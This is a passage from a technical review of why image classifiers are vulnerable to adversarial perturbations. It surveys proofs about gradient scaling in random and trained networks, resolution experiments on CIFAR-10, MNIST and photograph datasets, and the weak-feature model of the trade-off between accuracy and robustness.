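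That observation is correct, but it doesn't support the conclusion. It shows only that some points are far away, whereas ruling out adversarial examples would require showing that the images in question are not close. It also holds when there is only one input, so it doesn't depend on dimension. Tanay and Griffin's unregularised classifier is a counterexample to the conclusion, because it is linear and barely perceptible changes fool it.

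For actual images, the distances have an upper bound. If a uniformly mid-grey image lies on the boundary, changing each pixel by at most half its range is always enough to reach it. Dube acknowledges that pixel values have a limited range but says that the distances can still be fairly large. Some are, but typical distances can be far smaller. For images with independent, uniformly random pixels and a classifier with weights of equal size, the farthest possible image is 127.5 grey levels per pixel from the boundary at any resolution. The standard deviation of the distance is 2.6 grey levels per pixel for 784 pixels and 0.26 for 78,400. Natural images are not random noise, so this example shows only that the maximum distance can be a poor guide to the typical one.

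Dube reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for classes that occupy bounded regions of the input space. If images are spread evenly through such a region and pixel values are bounded, the average 2-norm distance from an image to the region's surface shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. The proof requires other classes to surround each region completely, and a single flat boundary can't enclose a region.

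## How the gradients of deep networks scale with input dimension

For a single neuron with n inputs and standard starting weights, the largest shift an attacker can cause grows as √n, while the clean score stays about the same size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that a wide class of deep networks scales in the same way before training. Other researchers proved more directly that a tiny step along the gradient reverses the output of most random networks. Training could in principle remove this weakness, but proofs from 2022 and 2023 describe cases in which training produces a fragile network even though a robust one exists.

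### The gradient before training

The theorems of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues cover feedforward networks, whose signals pass from input to output without loops, built from linear connections and ReLUs. They rest on five assumptions:

- Each ReLU is active half of the time, independently of the weights.
- The units form layers, and a path from input to output passes through each layer at most once.
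- Each weight has mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs its unit receives.
- Weights in different layers are independent.
- Different weights of the same unit are uncorrelated.

The variance rule, called He initialisation, is the usual way to set the starting weights of ReLU networks. Its factor of 2 makes up for the ReLUs that output zero. Drawing all of a network's weights independently by this rule satisfies every assumption about the weights, and the assumption about ReLUs is usually a very good approximation.

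Under these assumptions, the 2-norm of a class score's gradient doesn't depend on the input dimension n. Each entry of the gradient has a typical size proportional to 1/√n, and the 1-norm therefore grows as √n, if the network also meets a symmetry condition. The paths from an input value to the output must pass through units with the same numbers of incoming connections, whichever input value they start from. Fully connected networks satisfy this condition exactly, because every unit receives all the values of the previous layer. Convolutional networks satisfy it except near the edges of the image.

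At a fixed budget per pixel, the first-order increase in the loss also grows as √n. It would be seven times as large for a 224 by 224 colour photograph as for a CIFAR-10 picture. If the symmetry condition fails, a few input values may account for most of the gradient, and its 1-norm can then be much smaller for the same 2-norm.

The gradient of the loss also depends on the network's confidence. If the network assigns 10% probability to each of ten classes, the gradient's 2-norm is about 0.95 times that of a typical score gradient. If the correct class rises to 90% and the others share the rest equally, the factor falls to 0.105. Higher confidence in the correct class therefore lowers the loss gradient at every image size, but doesn't change how the gradient grows with n.

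### Why the architecture drops out

In the proof, the gradient entry for an input is a sum over all paths of active units from that input to the output, where each path contributes the product of its weights. Because the weights have mean zero and are uncorrelated, squaring this sum and averaging over random weights leaves only the squares of the individual products. Each connection contributes a factor equal to the variance of its weight, which is 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit, times one half for the chance that the ReLU is active.

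For example, suppose a network for MNIST digits has 784 inputs, hidden layers of 100 and 50 units, and one output. There are 100 × 50 = 5,000 paths from any pixel to the output, and each adds 1/784 × 1/100 × 1/50 on average to the square of that pixel's gradient entry. The total is 1/784, so the entry has a typical size of 1/28. The widths of the hidden layers cancel because doubling a layer's width doubles the number of paths and halves what each one adds. Adding a layer leaves the total unchanged for the same reason.

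For networks with less regular connections, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues imagine a random walk that starts at the output and moves backwards, choosing among each unit's incoming connections with equal probability. The probability of following a path equals that path's contribution to the average squared 2-norm of the gradient. The walk always ends at some input, so the contributions of all paths add up to 1, which is therefore the average squared 2-norm. Under the symmetry condition, each input's share of this total is 1/n.

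Average pooling is an exception. It replaces a block of values with their mean, so its weights are fixed and much smaller than He initialisation would make them. A pooling layer that averages blocks of *a* values divides the gradient's 2-norm by √*a*. If pooling alone reduces each channel of an image to one value, the 1-norm of the gradient no longer grows with *n*. In tests on CIFAR-10, networks with average pooling were more robust than similar networks that shrank the image by other means, but less robust than the theorem predicts. Training had made their gradients about ten times as large as they were at initialisation.

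A smaller gradient also helps only if the score doesn't shrink with it. For example, if a network averages pixels that are randomly lighter or darker than mid-grey, the score shrinks too, and the attacker's advantage still grows as √n.

The theorems don't cover residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output, because the added connections don't follow the variance rule. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expected the same principles to apply to these networks.

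### One step across the boundary

A large gradient shows that the output changes quickly at the input itself. To prove that an adversarial example exists nearby, one also has to show that the output keeps changing at that rate until its sign flips. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, give a short argument for a network with k hidden units:

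f(x) = (a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + aₖψ(wₖ·x)) / √k.

Here ψ is a fixed nonlinear function, each a is +1 or −1 at random, and each w is a random vector of length about 1. The sign of f(x) is the decision. The input has length √n, so a typical input value has size 1. Three facts then hold with high probability:

1. The output is about 1 in size. Each w·x is typically about 1, and k such terms with random signs add up to about √k, which the division by √k cancels.
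2. The gradient has a length of about 1, by the same reasoning applied to a sum of vectors.
3. The gradient changes slowly. If ψ is smooth, moving the input a distance r changes the gradient by at most about r/√n, apart from logarithmic factors.

Over a distance of 1, the gradient therefore barely changes, and the output changes at a rate of about 1 along it, so a step of length about 1 is enough to flip the output's sign. For wide ReLU networks, the required length has approximately the same distribution as the absolute value of a standard normal variable. It is therefore below 0.67 for half of all random networks and below 2 for about 95% of them, whatever the input dimension.

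A step of length 1 spread roughly evenly over n input values changes each value by about 1/√n. The table assumes that an input value of 1 corresponds to a fifth of the pixel range, or 51 grey levels.

| Input | n | Step length as a share of the input's length | Typical change per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 3.6% | 1.8 grey levels |
| CIFAR-10 picture | 3,072 | 1.8% | 0.92 grey levels |
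| 224 by 224 colour photograph | 150,528 | 0.26% | 0.13 grey levels |

As with the equal-weight linear classifier, the 2-norm of the step is the same at every input size, and only the change per value shrinks as the input grows. This result depends on the output staying near 1, which requires the heavy cancellation described in the previous section.

### What each proof added

Daniely and Schacham (2020) gave the first proof of this kind for the 2-norm in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. It applies to networks whose layers become much narrower from input to output. They showed that the gradient can't become very short anywhere in a small ball around the input, so an attacker who keeps following it eventually pushes the output past zero. They did not show that such networks are nearly linear. The narrowing matters because, when a random layer has far more inputs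 than outputs, its output can still move in every direction after many of the inputs have gone to zero.

Bubeck and colleagues replaced this continuous path with a single step and allowed the hidden layer to be wider than the input. They noted that, for ReLU networks, the attacker could use the same direction for every input, namely the sum of each w multiplied by its a. Their proof did not cover ReLU networks with about as many hidden units as input dimensions, or networks whose width is exponential in the input dimension.

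Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the single-step result to any fixed number of layers. To show that the gradient changes little throughout a ball, they check a fine grid of points. Its size grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so they build the grid at the narrowest layer the signal has passed so far. They also found that the result can fail if the depth grows as a sufficiently high power of n, because a random ReLU network can then compute an almost constant function, which has no sign change for an attacker to reach.

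The limits on width left open the possibility that exponentially wide networks are more robust. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, ruled this out. They prove near-linearity only along the gradient, which is enough for a gradient step. The gradient depends on the same random weights as the output. To handle this dependence, they split each first-layer weight vector into a part along the input and a part perpendicular to it. The activity of the hidden units at that input depends only on the part along it, so the perpendicular part remains random and independent. In the proof, the step length grows with n, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly. The most general form of the proof doesn't establish how fast the probability of success approaches 1.

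Convolutional networks took longer to analyze because they reuse the same weights at every position. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, June 2025) proves that they have adversarial examples without using gradients. Suppose each position of the input holds c channels, and the same rotation acts on the channels at every position. Because the first layer's weights are random, rotated inputs are statistically equivalent. If the activation function is odd, meaning that ψ(−z) = −ψ(z), reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output, so half of the rotated copies give a positive output and half give a negative one. When c is large and a set contains half of all rotations, nearly every rotation is close to one in the set, so some slightly rotated copy of the input almost certainly gives an output of the opposite sign.

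This result proves that an adversarial example exists but gives no method for finding it. The guaranteed distance also depends on the number of channels. For an ordinary three-channel colour image, the formula allows a perturbation larger than the image itself, so it gives no useful guarantee.

In February 2026, Daniely and Mehalel's *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* showed that a single gradient step is again enough to find an adversarial perturbation, with probability at least 95%. The proof uses a Fourier decomposition to bound how much a random convolutional layer can stretch its input. The perturbation's length is about 1/√n of the input's length, where n is the number of input values. This is close to the smallest possible in general, since flipping the sign of a random linear score already requires a step of that order. However, the result requires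 the number of input channels to be at least a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions. That logarithm is about 11 for a 224 by 224 image, so three colour channels would be enough only if the constant were small.

| Work | Networks | Conditions on width and depth | Perturbation length divided by input length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected, ReLU | Fixed depth; each layer a vanishing fraction of the one before | 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors |
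| Bubeck and colleagues | Two layers | Smooth: width less than exponential in n. ReLU: width from about n log²n to about exp(n^0.24) | About 1/√n |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected, ReLU | Fixed depth; no exponential gap between the narrowest and widest layers | About 1/√n, times a constant that grows exponentially with depth |
| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected, general activations | Width grows with n, with no upper limit | Slightly above 1/√n |
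| Daniely | Convolutional | Odd activations: any width and depth. ReLU: fixed depth, with channel counts growing faster than log n | At most about 1/√c, up to logarithmic factors for ReLU |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth activations | Fixed depth; channel counts at least of order log of the number of positions and not rising much between layers | About 1/√n |

The proofs of these guarantees can require enormous networks. Bartlett and colleagues assume that the width of the narrowest layer, counting the input, is at least the logarithm of the widest layer's width, with that logarithm raised to the power of 240 times the number of hidden layers. For one hidden layer and the photograph's input dimension, the required width exceeds 10^250, even if an unspecified constant in the formula is set to 1. Bartlett and colleagues didn't try to make the condition tight, and experiments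 by Bubeck and colleagues found the same behaviour in deeper networks of practical size. The proofs are therefore better evidence for the mechanism than for how any particular network behaves.

### From random to trained networks

An untrained network hasn't learned a task, so flipping its output doesn't cause a meaningful error. Training also makes the weights depend on the data, which breaks the assumptions behind all of these proofs. Training could reduce the cancellation in the score, and the resulting larger score would take a longer step to flip. The evidence that trained networks still follow the √n rule comes from experiments that vary image size.

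Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur measured how much gradients change along an attack's path, and their results suggest that trained networks often don't stay nearly linear. The distance to an adversarial example may still be short. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones. They then attacked 1,000 digits scaled to a length of 28, and for most of them, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units.

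Many networks can fit the same training data, so a proof about trained networks has to identify which one training produces. For two-layer ReLU networks, this is partly known when training uses the logistic loss and gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, its weights keep growing, but their direction converges. The limit satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising the sum of squared weights while giving every training example a margin of at least 1.

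For a linear classifier without a constant term, solving this problem puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example in the 2-norm. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that the same preference can instead make a two-layer network non-robust.

### When small weights make a network fragile

One of their examples shows how this happens. Take n training inputs, each with a single non-zero value of √n in a different position, and put half of them in each class. Two networks, each with one hidden ReLU per training input, give every example a margin of exactly 1:

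- In the robust network, each unit has a threshold that keeps it inactive unless the input is close to its own training example. Flipping the output takes a perturbation with a 2-norm of at least √n/2.
- In the fragile network, the units have no threshold and half the weight on their inputs. At any training example, all the other units are exactly at the point where they would switch on.

The fragile network has smaller weights, so it is the better of the two by the standard that training follows. Suppose n = 10,000 and the input belongs to the positive class, with one value of 100 and the rest zero. An attacker raises the 5,000 values that belong to negative examples by 0.04 each. Each negative unit lowers the fragile network's score by 0.0004, and together they lower it by 2, from 1 to −1. This perturbation has a 2-norm of 2.8, whereas the robust network withstands any perturbation with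 a 2-norm below 50.

Vardi and colleagues proved a general version for training examples of length √n that are nearly perpendicular to one another. A sufficiently wide network can classify these examples so that changing the classification of any of them takes a perturbation with length of order √n. But gradient flow leads to a network that a much smaller perturbation fools, whatever the network's width or starting weights. If each class makes up a fixed share of the N training examples, this perturbation's length is at most of order √(n/N). It points along the sum of the positive examples minus the sum of the negative ones. The attacker subtracts it from positive examples and adds it to negative ones, so the same perturbation, up to sign, works for the whole training set and for every network that gradient flow might reach.

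The theorem holds for up to about n examples if they are almost exactly perpendicular, and the perturbation then has a bounded length. If the examples are random, it holds for only about √n/log n of them, which is at most a few dozen for the photograph's input dimension. The required perturbation length is then about n^(1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors.

In experiments with random inputs and labels, the effect persisted well beyond this limit. Vardi and colleagues used up to n^1.5 examples, or about 31,600 for n = 1,000. At least 92% of the examples had nearly the smallest margin, and a single perturbation much shorter than √n flipped the classification of all of these. Changing the hidden layer's width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. However, the networks had only memorised random labels, and the attacks were on training examples.

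*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new inputs. The data form clusters, each with one label and normally distributed variation around its centre. The centres have length √n and are nearly perpendicular, and the training set can be arbitrarily large. If it has enough examples to represent every cluster, gradient flow that reaches a low training loss produces a network that classifies new inputs accurately. A perturbation much shorter than √n still flips this network's output, although there is another two-layer network whose output flips only under perturbations of order √n. The perturbation depends only on the clusters, and the result again holds for networks of any width.

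This shows that a trained network can be accurate without being robust, even when the classes are far apart and a robust network exists. It also shows that adding hidden units isn't enough to make a network robust. Earlier theorems had suggested that a network needs many parameters to fit its training data without steep changes in output, but in this setting gradient flow doesn't produce such a network even with the extra parameters.

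The clusters must be few, or tight and nearly perpendicular. With 150,528 input values, exactly perpendicular centres and a standard deviation of 0.1 per value, the stated condition allows at most eight clusters. With a standard deviation of 1, it allows none. Photographs of a single class vary in far more complicated ways than these clusters do, and photographs of different classes share patterns of light and colour, so they are far from perpendicular.

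Both proofs also concern two-layer networks, perturbations measured in the 2-norm, and training that continues indefinitely. In their experiments, Vardi and colleagues trained until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰, which takes much longer than ordinary classifier training. No one has proved that training a deep network on photographs for a normal length of time must lead to a fragile solution, or that the 1-norm of its gradient must keep growing as √n.

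## What experiments with image size show

To test whether trained networks become easier to fool as images get larger, researchers have kept the task fixed and changed the number of pixels. They either enlarge small images by repeating their pixels, which adds no detail, or shrink large images, which removes some detail.

The theory for untrained networks gives a baseline for the results. If the decision boundary stays at the same 2-norm distance from the image at every size, doubling the image's side length halves the change per input value needed to reach the boundary.

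### CIFAR-10 pictures enlarged by copying

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by duplicating pixels. This raises n from 3,072 to 196,608 and √n by a factor of eight. At each size they trained networks with eight convolutional layers, some with ordinary training and others with adversarial training against PGD at various strengths. The networks had the same number of parameters at every size. For the larger images, they spaced each filter's inputs two, four or eight pixels apart so that the filter covered about the same part of the scene.

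The researchers then attacked test pictures with PGD at a budget of 0.08% of the pixel range, or about a fifth of a grey level. After ordinary training, the average 1-norm of the loss gradient grew in proportion to √n, as the theorems predict for untrained networks. Vulnerability rose with the gradient norm, while accuracy on unaltered pictures was the same at every size.

PGD training weakened this growth, and stronger training weakened it further, until the gradient no longer depended on image size. Most of this improvement came with almost no loss of accuracy, but accuracy had begun to fall by the time the dependence was nearly gone. PGD-trained networks had about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability at all four image sizes, as if they had first shrunk the images back to 32 pixels a side.

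After about 50 passes through the training data, the gradient norm on the training pictures no longer depended on image size, even without PGD training, but on the test pictures it kept growing as √n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that, away from the training examples, networks tend to return to the gradients they had before training. At 256 pixels a side, the test error kept falling throughout training, but after 40 to 50 passes the test loss began to rise and the networks became more vulnerable. The last few points of accuracy therefore came with much larger gradients, and stopping earlier would have been a partial defence.

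An enlarged picture contains no more information than the small one, and a network that averaged each block of copied pixels would be no easier to fool at larger sizes. Ordinary training didn't produce such a network, and the design of the networks did little to favour averaging. The first layer's widely spaced filters read only one pixel from each block, and the pooling layers kept the highest response in a neighbourhood instead of the average. A design that averages more might show a weaker effect.

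Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested images whose larger versions contained real extra detail. They merged similar ImageNet classes into 12 larger ones, with about 80,000 images of 256 by 256 pixels, and trained networks on these images and on shrunken copies. Vulnerability depended on image size in essentially the same way as before. But this time PGD training achieved a much better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability on the full-size images than on the shrunken ones. The extra detail helped networks trained to resist attacks, so shrinking every image before classification would have been a worse defence.

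### Enlarged digits and the role of image complexity

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, used the same copying method to enlarge MNIST digits from 28 pixels a side to 56 and 112. With ordinary training, the networks for larger digits were far easier to fool. The team measured perturbations in the 2-norm. If the 2-norm distance to the boundary had been constant, as in the benchmark, networks for all three image sizes would have been equally easy to fool, so the effect was stronger than the benchmark predicts.

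Adversarial training reversed the order, and the 2-norm of the perturbation needed to fool a network now doubled each time the image's side length doubled. This means the change per pixel was the same at every size. Tanay and Griffin had found the same scaling for regularised linear classifiers.

Shafahi and colleagues proved that replacing each pixel of a digit with a b by b block of copies increases the best achievable robustness, measured in the 2-norm, by a factor of b. A perturbation of the small digit with 2-norm ε becomes a perturbation of the large one with 2-norm bε, so no classifier for large digits can gain more than a factor of b over the best classifier for small ones. Averaging each block turns any perturbation of 2-norm bε into one of at most ε, so a classifier that averages first and then applies the best small-digit classifier gains the full factor. Copying pixels thus makes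 the task neither harder nor easier when perturbations are scaled by b, and the weakness of the ordinarily trained networks came from training.

The team suspected that their adversarially trained networks were close to the best achievable robustness, because the required perturbation doubled as predicted and each network went abruptly from robust to vulnerable as the perturbation budget grew. But any network that averages the blocks would show the doubling, even if its underlying rule for small digits were far from the best.

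To separate the effect of image size from that of content, Shafahi and colleagues compared 56 by 56 images of digits, which have 3,136 input values, with CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072. Both tasks have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The team concluded that the complexity of the images (roughly, how widely images of the same class vary) explains more than their dimension does about why adversarial training works better on some datasets than on others. Digits vary little, and their neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

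This comparison shows that two tasks of equal dimension can differ greatly in robustness, but it doesn't show that complexity is the reason. The team didn't measure complexity, and the two datasets differ in other ways. Nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white, which makes small changes easier to discard than in photographs. The CIFAR-10 networks of that time also weren't close to a fundamental limit on robustness, since later ones were much more robust at the same dimension.

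### Photographs at four resolutions

In 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested a wider range of networks on images with real detail. They used three datasets:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of dishes in 30 classes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 pictures made by ten AI image generators, and the task is to name the generator.

The researchers shrank every image to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, or between 12,288 and 480,000 input values. At each size they trained four kinds of network: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and a small classifier on top of CLIP, an image encoder trained on pictures from the web. Each kind had an undefended version, an adversarially trained version and two versions that first clean the input, one with JPEG compression and the other with a denoising network. That made 64 networks for each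 of three datasets, or 192 in all.

For each image, the attack took small gradient steps until the classification changed, which gives an estimate of the smallest perturbation needed. The team measured perturbation size as the mean squared change per input value and recorded the threshold that was enough for 90% of the correctly classified images. The table gives the square root of that threshold, in grey levels, for the most robust network at each resolution.

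| Dataset | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels | Fall in mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 15 times |
| Food-30 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 5.6 times |
| ResynthDB | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 22 times |

The same trend appeared at other success rates. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the trend is strongest for ResynthDB because telling generators apart relies on weaker cues than recognising a dish does.

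The fall would be larger if the 2-norm distance to the boundary stayed constant. The number of input values rises by a factor of (400/64)², or 39, so the mean squared change would fall by the same factor. It fell by less for the most robust networks, so their boundaries moved further away in the 2-norm as the images grew. On Food-30, the 2-norm of the required perturbation rose from 2.0 to 5.2. It would have risen to 12.3 if image size had no effect on the change needed per value.

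Individual networks varied much more than the most robust ones suggest. The next table shows the factor by which the mean squared change fell between 64 and 400 pixels for each kind of network.

| Network | Food-30, undefended | Food-30, adversarially trained | ResynthDB, undefended | ResynthDB, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 28 | 14 | 92 | 342 |
| ResNet-50 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 132 | 235 |
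| EfficientNet | 14 | 13 | 8.4 | 23 |
| CLIP | 6.5 | 4.9 | 26 | 26 |

On these two datasets, every combination of network and defence could be fooled by a smaller change at 400 pixels than at 64, but the size of the drop varied widely. On Food-30, the required change shrank by less than the benchmark factor of 39 for all the networks in the table, while on ResynthDB it shrank by much more than that for two of the four designs. A single law based on the number of inputs can't account for factors ranging from 5 to 342.

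Some of the perturbations were also too small to matter in practice. Fooling the undefended ResNet-50 on ResynthDB at 400 pixels took a typical change of only 0.06 grey levels, and saving the altered image as an 8-bit file would erase most changes of that size.

### Attacks that aim for a chosen class

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also attacked the most robust networks with a particular wrong class as the target. These targeted attacks became easier as resolution increased too, but they always needed larger changes than attacks that accept any wrong class. Averaged over targets, the mean squared change was 2.2 to 3.9 times as large, so the typical change per value was 1.5 to 2 times as large. For the hardest target class, the mean squared change was 3.0 to 6.5 times as large.

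On Food-30, the average ratio fell steadily from 3.6 at 64 pixels to 2.6 at 400, and on VegSeed it fell from 3.8 to about 2.2. On ResynthDB it fell from 3.5 to 2.3 at 128 pixels, then rose to 3.9 at 400. The team attributes this rise to numerical fluctuations, since the perturbations at 400 pixels are extremely small. But the most robust network on ResynthDB also changes with resolution, so the ratios there partly compare different networks. The team tuned the step size for the untargeted attacks but kept it fixed for the targeted ones, which may have widened the gap.

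The ratio could help distinguish between explanations. The team proved that it approaches 1 as n grows if the images of each class spread widely enough over the input space. But in the linear account, the distances to all rival classes can shrink at the same rate, which would leave the ratio unchanged. The ratios fell on two datasets, which fits the first prediction better, but they are still above 2 at 480,000 input values.

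### What else changes with resolution

Shrinking a photograph reduces the number of values an attacker can alter, but it also removes fine texture, so a network for small images has to rely on larger shapes and patches of colour. With ResynthDB this may change the task, because some traces that identify a generator may exist only at fine scales. Networks for larger images were generally more accurate on unaltered pictures. If the extra accuracy came from faint, fine detail, a small perturbation could more easily change their decisions for reasons unrelated to the number of inputs.

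Adversarial training may also have used much weaker perturbations per value on larger images. The settings were the same at every resolution, with at most 200 steps of size 0.01. If 0.01 is the 2-norm of each step, as is usual for this kind of attack, the training perturbations could reach a 2-norm of at most 2. Spread over the whole image, that is 4.6 grey levels per value at 64 pixels but only 0.74 at 400. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared networks trained with the same budget per value at every size, which may be why strong adversarial training removed the size effect in their experiment but not in this one.

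The CLIP results are the clearest sign that input dimension isn't the whole explanation. CLIP accepts only images of 224 by 224 pixels, so a preparation step resizes every picture, whether it started with 64 pixels a side or 400. The encoder therefore always receives 150,528 values, and its weights stayed the same because the team trained only the small classifier on top. Even so, the mean squared change needed to fool the undefended version fell by a factor of 6.5 on Food-30 and 26 on ResynthDB.

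If the attacker alters the picture before it is resized, the smoothness of the perturbations to small images could explain much of this fall. Each pixel of a 64 by 64 image spreads over about 12 pixels of the enlarged one, so the attacker can add only smooth patterns. At 256 or 400 pixels, the attacker can also add fine patterns, to which the encoder may be more sensitive. For a linear score whose weights vary independently from pixel to pixel, restricting the perturbation to blocks of 12 equal pixels would multiply the required mean squared change by 12. That factor is larger than the fall on Food-30 but smaller than the fall on ResynthDB. If the attacker alters the picture after resizing, the attacker can change the same number of values at every image size, so the fall must come from the content of the images and the classifier trained on them.

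### Changing only the number of perturbed values

A cleaner test keeps the network and images the same and restricts the attacker. *How Many Dimensions Are Required To Find an Adversarial Example* (Godfrey, 2023) confines perturbations to a fixed subspace of the input space and varies the subspace's dimension. This setting also covers attackers who control only some of a model's inputs, or only one type of input, such as the images in a model that takes both images and text.

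The success rate of PGD rose with both the perturbation budget and the dimension of the subspace. In a smaller subspace, PGD needed a larger budget to reach the same success rate, and how much larger depended on the norm.

The first-order account predicts this trade-off. If an attacker can change only m of the n input values and the entries of the gradient have similar sizes, the required budget rises by a factor of n/m under the max norm. Under the 2-norm it rises by a factor of only √(n/m), the rule that Fawzi and colleagues found for random subspaces. An attacker limited to a tenth of the values would need ten times the max-norm budget, but only 3.2 times the 2-norm budget.

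Because the network stays the same, this effect can't come from training, architecture or image content. It supports the claim that many small changes add up in trained networks. It doesn't establish that a network built for larger images is easier to fool, because that network's weights and clean score can change along with its number of inputs.

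## Why accurate classifiers rely on many weak features

Thousands of inputs that are almost useless individually can together identify the class nearly perfectly, so training for accuracy gives weight to all of them. These weights also let an attacker's small changes to many inputs add up. A classifier that used only a handful of pixels would barely react to small changes spread over a whole image, but ordinary training seldom produces one.

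### One strong feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes this situation with a simple model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p, for example 95%, and −y otherwise. Each of n weak features is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small, of order 1/√n. For a given label, all the features are independent.

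Suppose η = 3/√n. The average of the weak features then has mean 3y/√n and standard deviation 1/√n, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, and its sign is right 99.87% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 6/√n against the label moves the mean to −3y/√n, which makes the sign wrong 99.87% of the time.

| n | Mean of a weak feature (η) | Accuracy of one weak feature | Shift per feature that reverses the average | The same shift in grey levels |
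|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.107 | 54.3% | 0.214 | 10.9 |
| 150,528 | 0.0077 | 50.3% | 0.0155 | 0.79 |

The last column assumes that each weak feature is a pixel value whose noise has a standard deviation of 51 grey levels, a fifth of the range. When there are as many features as values in a 224 by 224 colour photograph, changing each value by less than one grey level makes an almost perfect classifier almost always wrong.

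Tsipras and colleagues also show why training spreads weight evenly across the weak features. Suppose a classifier gave two weak features different weights. Swapping the two weights would produce an equally good classifier, because the features have the same distribution. Averaging the two classifiers gives one with a smaller 2-norm and no higher loss, so it does better in any training that penalises the 2-norm. The best solution therefore gives all weak features equal weight. For a given 2-norm, equal weights are also the most vulnerable to a max-norm attack, as in the earlier photograph example.

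The required shift shrinks with n only because of the model's assumption that each feature's signal shrinks too. If the mean stayed at 0.107 with 150,528 features, reversing the average would still take a shift of 0.214.

Pooling also depends on the noise being independent, which it isn't in real images. If every pair of weak features had a correlation of 0.01 for a given label, the standard deviation of the noise in their average could never fall below 0.1. The best classifier using the 150,528 weak features would then be right only 53% of the time.

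### The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, and no attacker with a budget below 1 can change that. Adding the weak features raises its accuracy above 99% but exposes it to attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, even with unlimited training data, no classifier can be both as accurate as the second and as robust as the first if the attacker's budget is at least 2η.

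The proof relies on the 5% of unaltered inputs in which the strong feature is wrong and the weak features point to the correct class. A highly accurate classifier has to follow the weak features on most of these inputs. An attacker can shift the weak features of an input whose strong feature is right so that it looks exactly like one of these inputs, and following the weak features then gives the wrong class. Inputs with a correct strong feature are 19 times as common as inputs with a wrong one. A classifier with 99% accuracy can therefore be right on at most 19% of attacked inputs, and one with 96% accuracy on at most 76%.

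Deep networks show a similar pattern. In experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 92.2% of unaltered images correctly. Adversarial training against changes of up to two grey levels lowered this to 89.6%, with 86.5% for four levels and 79.6% for eight. The leaderboard results described earlier show that more recent robust networks also lose accuracy on unaltered images. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) also found a trade-off between accuracy and robustness across 18 ImageNet networks with different designs. In its fitted formula, the max norm distance to an adversarial example falls by about two thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%.

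The trade-off also depends on the amount of training data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but the benefit disappeared and then reversed as they added images. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) argues that extra data can widen the difference between robust and standard models. This fits the weak-feature model, since a classifier needs a large training set to learn weak signals reliably.

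The theorem assumes that the strong, robust feature is only 95% reliable, and the limit disappears if that feature is always right, so it doesn't prove that every image task has this trade-off. The robust information in photographs may be much more reliable, since people recognise perturbed photographs easily. But even when a fully robust and accurate classifier exists, training may not find it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives a two-feature example in which ordinary training produces a fragile classifier instead, because it also uses the second, less robust feature.

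### Changes smaller than a pixel's precision

The weak-feature model provides a test of Goodfellow and colleagues' premise that a classifier should ignore changes smaller than one grey level, the precision of an 8-bit image.

In the photograph example, the average value of each pixel differs between the two classes by only 0.79 grey levels, which is less than the file's one-level precision. Rounding doesn't erase this difference. With noise of dozens of levels, a pixel whose average is 0.79 levels higher still rounds to a higher value more often. The rounding error has a standard deviation of about 0.29 levels, which is negligible next to noise of 51 levels, so a classifier that averages the rounded values is still right 99.87% of the time.

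If a classifier must give the same answer whenever no pixel changes by more than one grey level, its accuracy can't exceed 95%. The theorem applies because one grey level is larger than 2η. Ignoring changes below the precision of each pixel would lower accuracy by almost five percentage points, because an attacker's pattern of tiny changes is indistinguishable from the pattern that separates the classes.

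Goodfellow and colleagues restricted their formal claim to well-separated classes, and the classes in this model aren't well separated at a scale of one grey level. Their premise is still a reasonable standard for tasks where people can identify the class regardless of changes smaller than that. But a classifier that fails the standard may be responding to meaningful detail.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

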